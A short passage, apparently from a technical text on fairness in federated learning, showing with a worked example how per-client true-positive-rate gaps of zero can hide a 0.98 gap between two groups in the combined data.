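Scores based on each client's own data can also miss a gap in the combined data, even when every client reports honestly. Suppose one client has 99 positives from group A and one from group B, and the model correctly classifies all of them. Another client has one positive from group A and 99 from group B, and the model misclassifies all of them. Each client reports a TPR gap of zero and receives full weight. In the combined data, the TPR is 0.99 for group A and 0.01 for group B, a gap of 0.98.
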